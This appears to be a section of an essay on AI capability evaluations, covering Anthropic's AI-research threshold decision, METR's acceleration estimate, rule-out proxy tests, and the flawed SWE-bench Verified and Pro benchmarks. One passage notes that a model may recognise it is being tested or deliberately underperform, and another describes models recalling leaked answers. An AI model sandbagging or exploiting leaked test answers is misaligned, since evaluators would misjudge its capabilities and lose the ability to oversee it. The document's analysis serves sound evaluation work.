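Under Anthropic's policy, AI would cross the AI research threshold if models could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic judges the acceleration by whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

The question became pressing with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, Anthropic's capability index was rising 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on where one places the change in trend. Anthropic attributed the faster rise to human research rather than AI, and found that early claims of large gains from AI didn't hold up. It also argued that making staff about four times as productive doesn't make progress four times as fast.

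The last argument is sound. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and doesn't affect the other half, the whole job goes only

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Productivity figures are therefore a poor proxy for the pace of progress.

Anthropic again found no sustained doubling in July and repeated that judgement on 22 September in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main estimate was that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

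These findings don't strictly contradict Anthropic's judgement, because the 1.9 figure includes every cause of the faster pace, not just AI. If AI were responsible for 60% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old rate. But the interval includes values well above 2, and METR found that AI's contribution was growing, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic was above or below a twofold threshold.

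Outsiders can't easily check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify but argues that publishing the details could help others go faster.

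On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

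The short research tasks couldn't have supported this decision. They compare a model's work with a few hours or days of human effort, but Anthropic had to judge the combined effect of many models on a whole company.

### Whether to rely on cheap rule-out tests

A developer can run a cheap test on every checkpoint, while a trial with human participants takes weeks or months and covers one or two models. Frequent testing can reveal a jump in ability that would otherwise go unnoticed until the next full evaluation. Cheap tests are also more informative when models are far from dangerous, because these models all score close to zero on a hard target evaluation, which hides the differences between them.

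The safest kind of cheap test is an easier version of the target. It should meet the necessity condition, so its likely error is a false alarm, which leads to one unnecessary full evaluation. A set of questions about something else doesn't offer this protection, even if its results have correlated with the target's in the past.

Barnett and Thiergart think no test of behaviour can rule out a capability. A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right prompt, tool or training. They add that a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from examples while working. As with the necessity condition, they are more hopeful about tests for human misuse, at least when the attackers are amateurs and not a government.

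This argument applies to expensive evaluations too, so it doesn't show that cheap ones are especially bad. But it is a good reason to keep a safety margin and to treat a model's failure on a test as lowering the probability of danger without ruling it out.

Anthropic's research tasks could rule out danger only while models were too weak to pass them, so they stopped being useful just as models approached the threshold. A developer who waits until then to build a replacement will have to make the safety decision without one. Cheap rule-out tests are therefore reasonable for models well below a threshold, if the developer has a harder evaluation ready. A low score shouldn't be enough to clear a model when other evidence suggests it is close to the threshold.

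### Signs that a proxy has expired

Scores near the maximum are the easiest sign that a test is out of date. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, because the best models could get nearly perfect scores. But a test used to rule out dangerous capability stops serving that purpose once models reach the rule-out level, even if scores can still rise. In the easier version of the language-model training task, that level is a 4-times speedup, and Mythos 5 and Opus 5 reach about 70 times. The task can still help compare models, but it can no longer show that they are below the danger threshold.

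A measure may also stop distinguishing between models even when the test's tasks still could. On an RNA-design test, Anthropic had reported how well a model predicted all the sequences and how good its best design was. It found that the newest models differed more clearly in the quality of their typical design and in their predictions for the top 5% of sequences. It added these measures but kept the original ones for comparisons with its human benchmarks, which avoids moving the threshold after seeing the results.

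Leaked questions or answers raise a model's scores without improving its ability. An evaluator can look for leaks by asking the model to recall a task it shouldn't know, or by comparing its scores on published tasks with its scores on new, private tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If only recent models score higher on the published tasks, that is a strong sign of a leak.

A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the proxy test without copying it, and the model may then improve much more on the proxy than on the target. Evaluators can detect this only by running both. Running both also shows whether a new training method or scaffold has changed how proxy scores relate to target scores. A model may also recognise that it is being tested or deliberately underperform, in which case a low score is poor evidence of what it can do.

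### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows that a widely used test can have serious faults long before anyone documents them. To prevent such faults, OpenAI had three experienced engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it kept 500. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of those 500 still had errors.

Progress then slowed. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them:

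- In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests called a function by the name get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
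- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to review, which were ones a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all of those were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best score was already 81%, so much of the slowdown may have come from the benchmark itself.

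Inside knowledge was common, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, accounting for 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number. GPT-5 had the answers it was trying to draw out, so OpenAI used another model to check that the questions hadn't revealed too much.

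Tests that reject correct work make models look weaker than they are, while leaked answers make them look stronger. The first error is dangerous if evaluators use a low score to rule out a capability. The two errors don't reliably cancel, because how much a model remembers of the leaked answers depends on its training data. Every proxy fitted to SWE-bench Verified scores, including PACE, therefore predicts these distortions along with real ability.

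OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the company Scale AI had designed to resist leaks. Its 731 public problems come from projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms, which Scale AI hoped would discourage developers from training on them. Experts also rewrote unclear problem descriptions. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

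OpenAI's recommendation of the replacement lasted about five months. The best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and found that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged problem and found that 249 were broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

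The estimate could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 problems that the filter had passed. Some broken problems were also too easy. If 30% are broken and the best model scores 80.3%, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. This is partly because some tests check too little of the requested work, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models may have guessed or remembered what the other tests required. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all changes made after the fault report.

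Both audits began with the tasks that looked most suspicious, which is an efficient way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how common they are. An evaluator who also reviews a random sample of the remaining tasks can estimate the total number of faults. OpenAI found that AI agents now make such checks much easier. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

### When to rerun the target evaluation

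A developer should choose the triggers for a new full evaluation before seeing the next model's results. The Forum reports that many developers set a size of performance gain, or a period of time, that requires deeper assessment however far away the threshold seems. A fuller set would be to rerun the target evaluation when:

1. a model's predicted score enters the safety margin, or its proxy score is higher than any calibration model's
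2. a model has a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, or comes from a new kind of training
3. three months have passed since the last full evaluation, or less if progress has sped up
4. at least two of the last five models with full results fall outside their 90% prediction intervals
5. someone finds a scaffold or prompting method that greatly improves an existing model
6. an audit finds leaked or faulty tasks, and removing them changes a decision
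7. other evidence contradicts the proxy, such as an incident or what staff see in daily use.

The fourth trigger would go off by chance about 8% of the time if the intervals were accurate, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. It requires full results from several recent models, so the developer has to keep running some full evaluations even when nothing seems wrong. Ndzomga's rule for when to choose new tasks isn't enough, because it checks only how the models rank.

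When new prompts or tools become available, the developer should retest older models too, since people may still be using those models. If any of the proxy's tasks have leaked, the developer should replace them and refit the prediction with results from recent models.

Sometimes the target evaluation is also out of date. Rerunning METR's current tasks won't give a reliable time horizon for a model that can already do 16 hours of work, and rerunning SWE-bench Verified would reuse its faulty tests. The developer then needs a harder or corrected target, which may take months to build. Until it is ready, the cautious choice is to treat the model as if it has the capability and apply the safeguards that capability would require.
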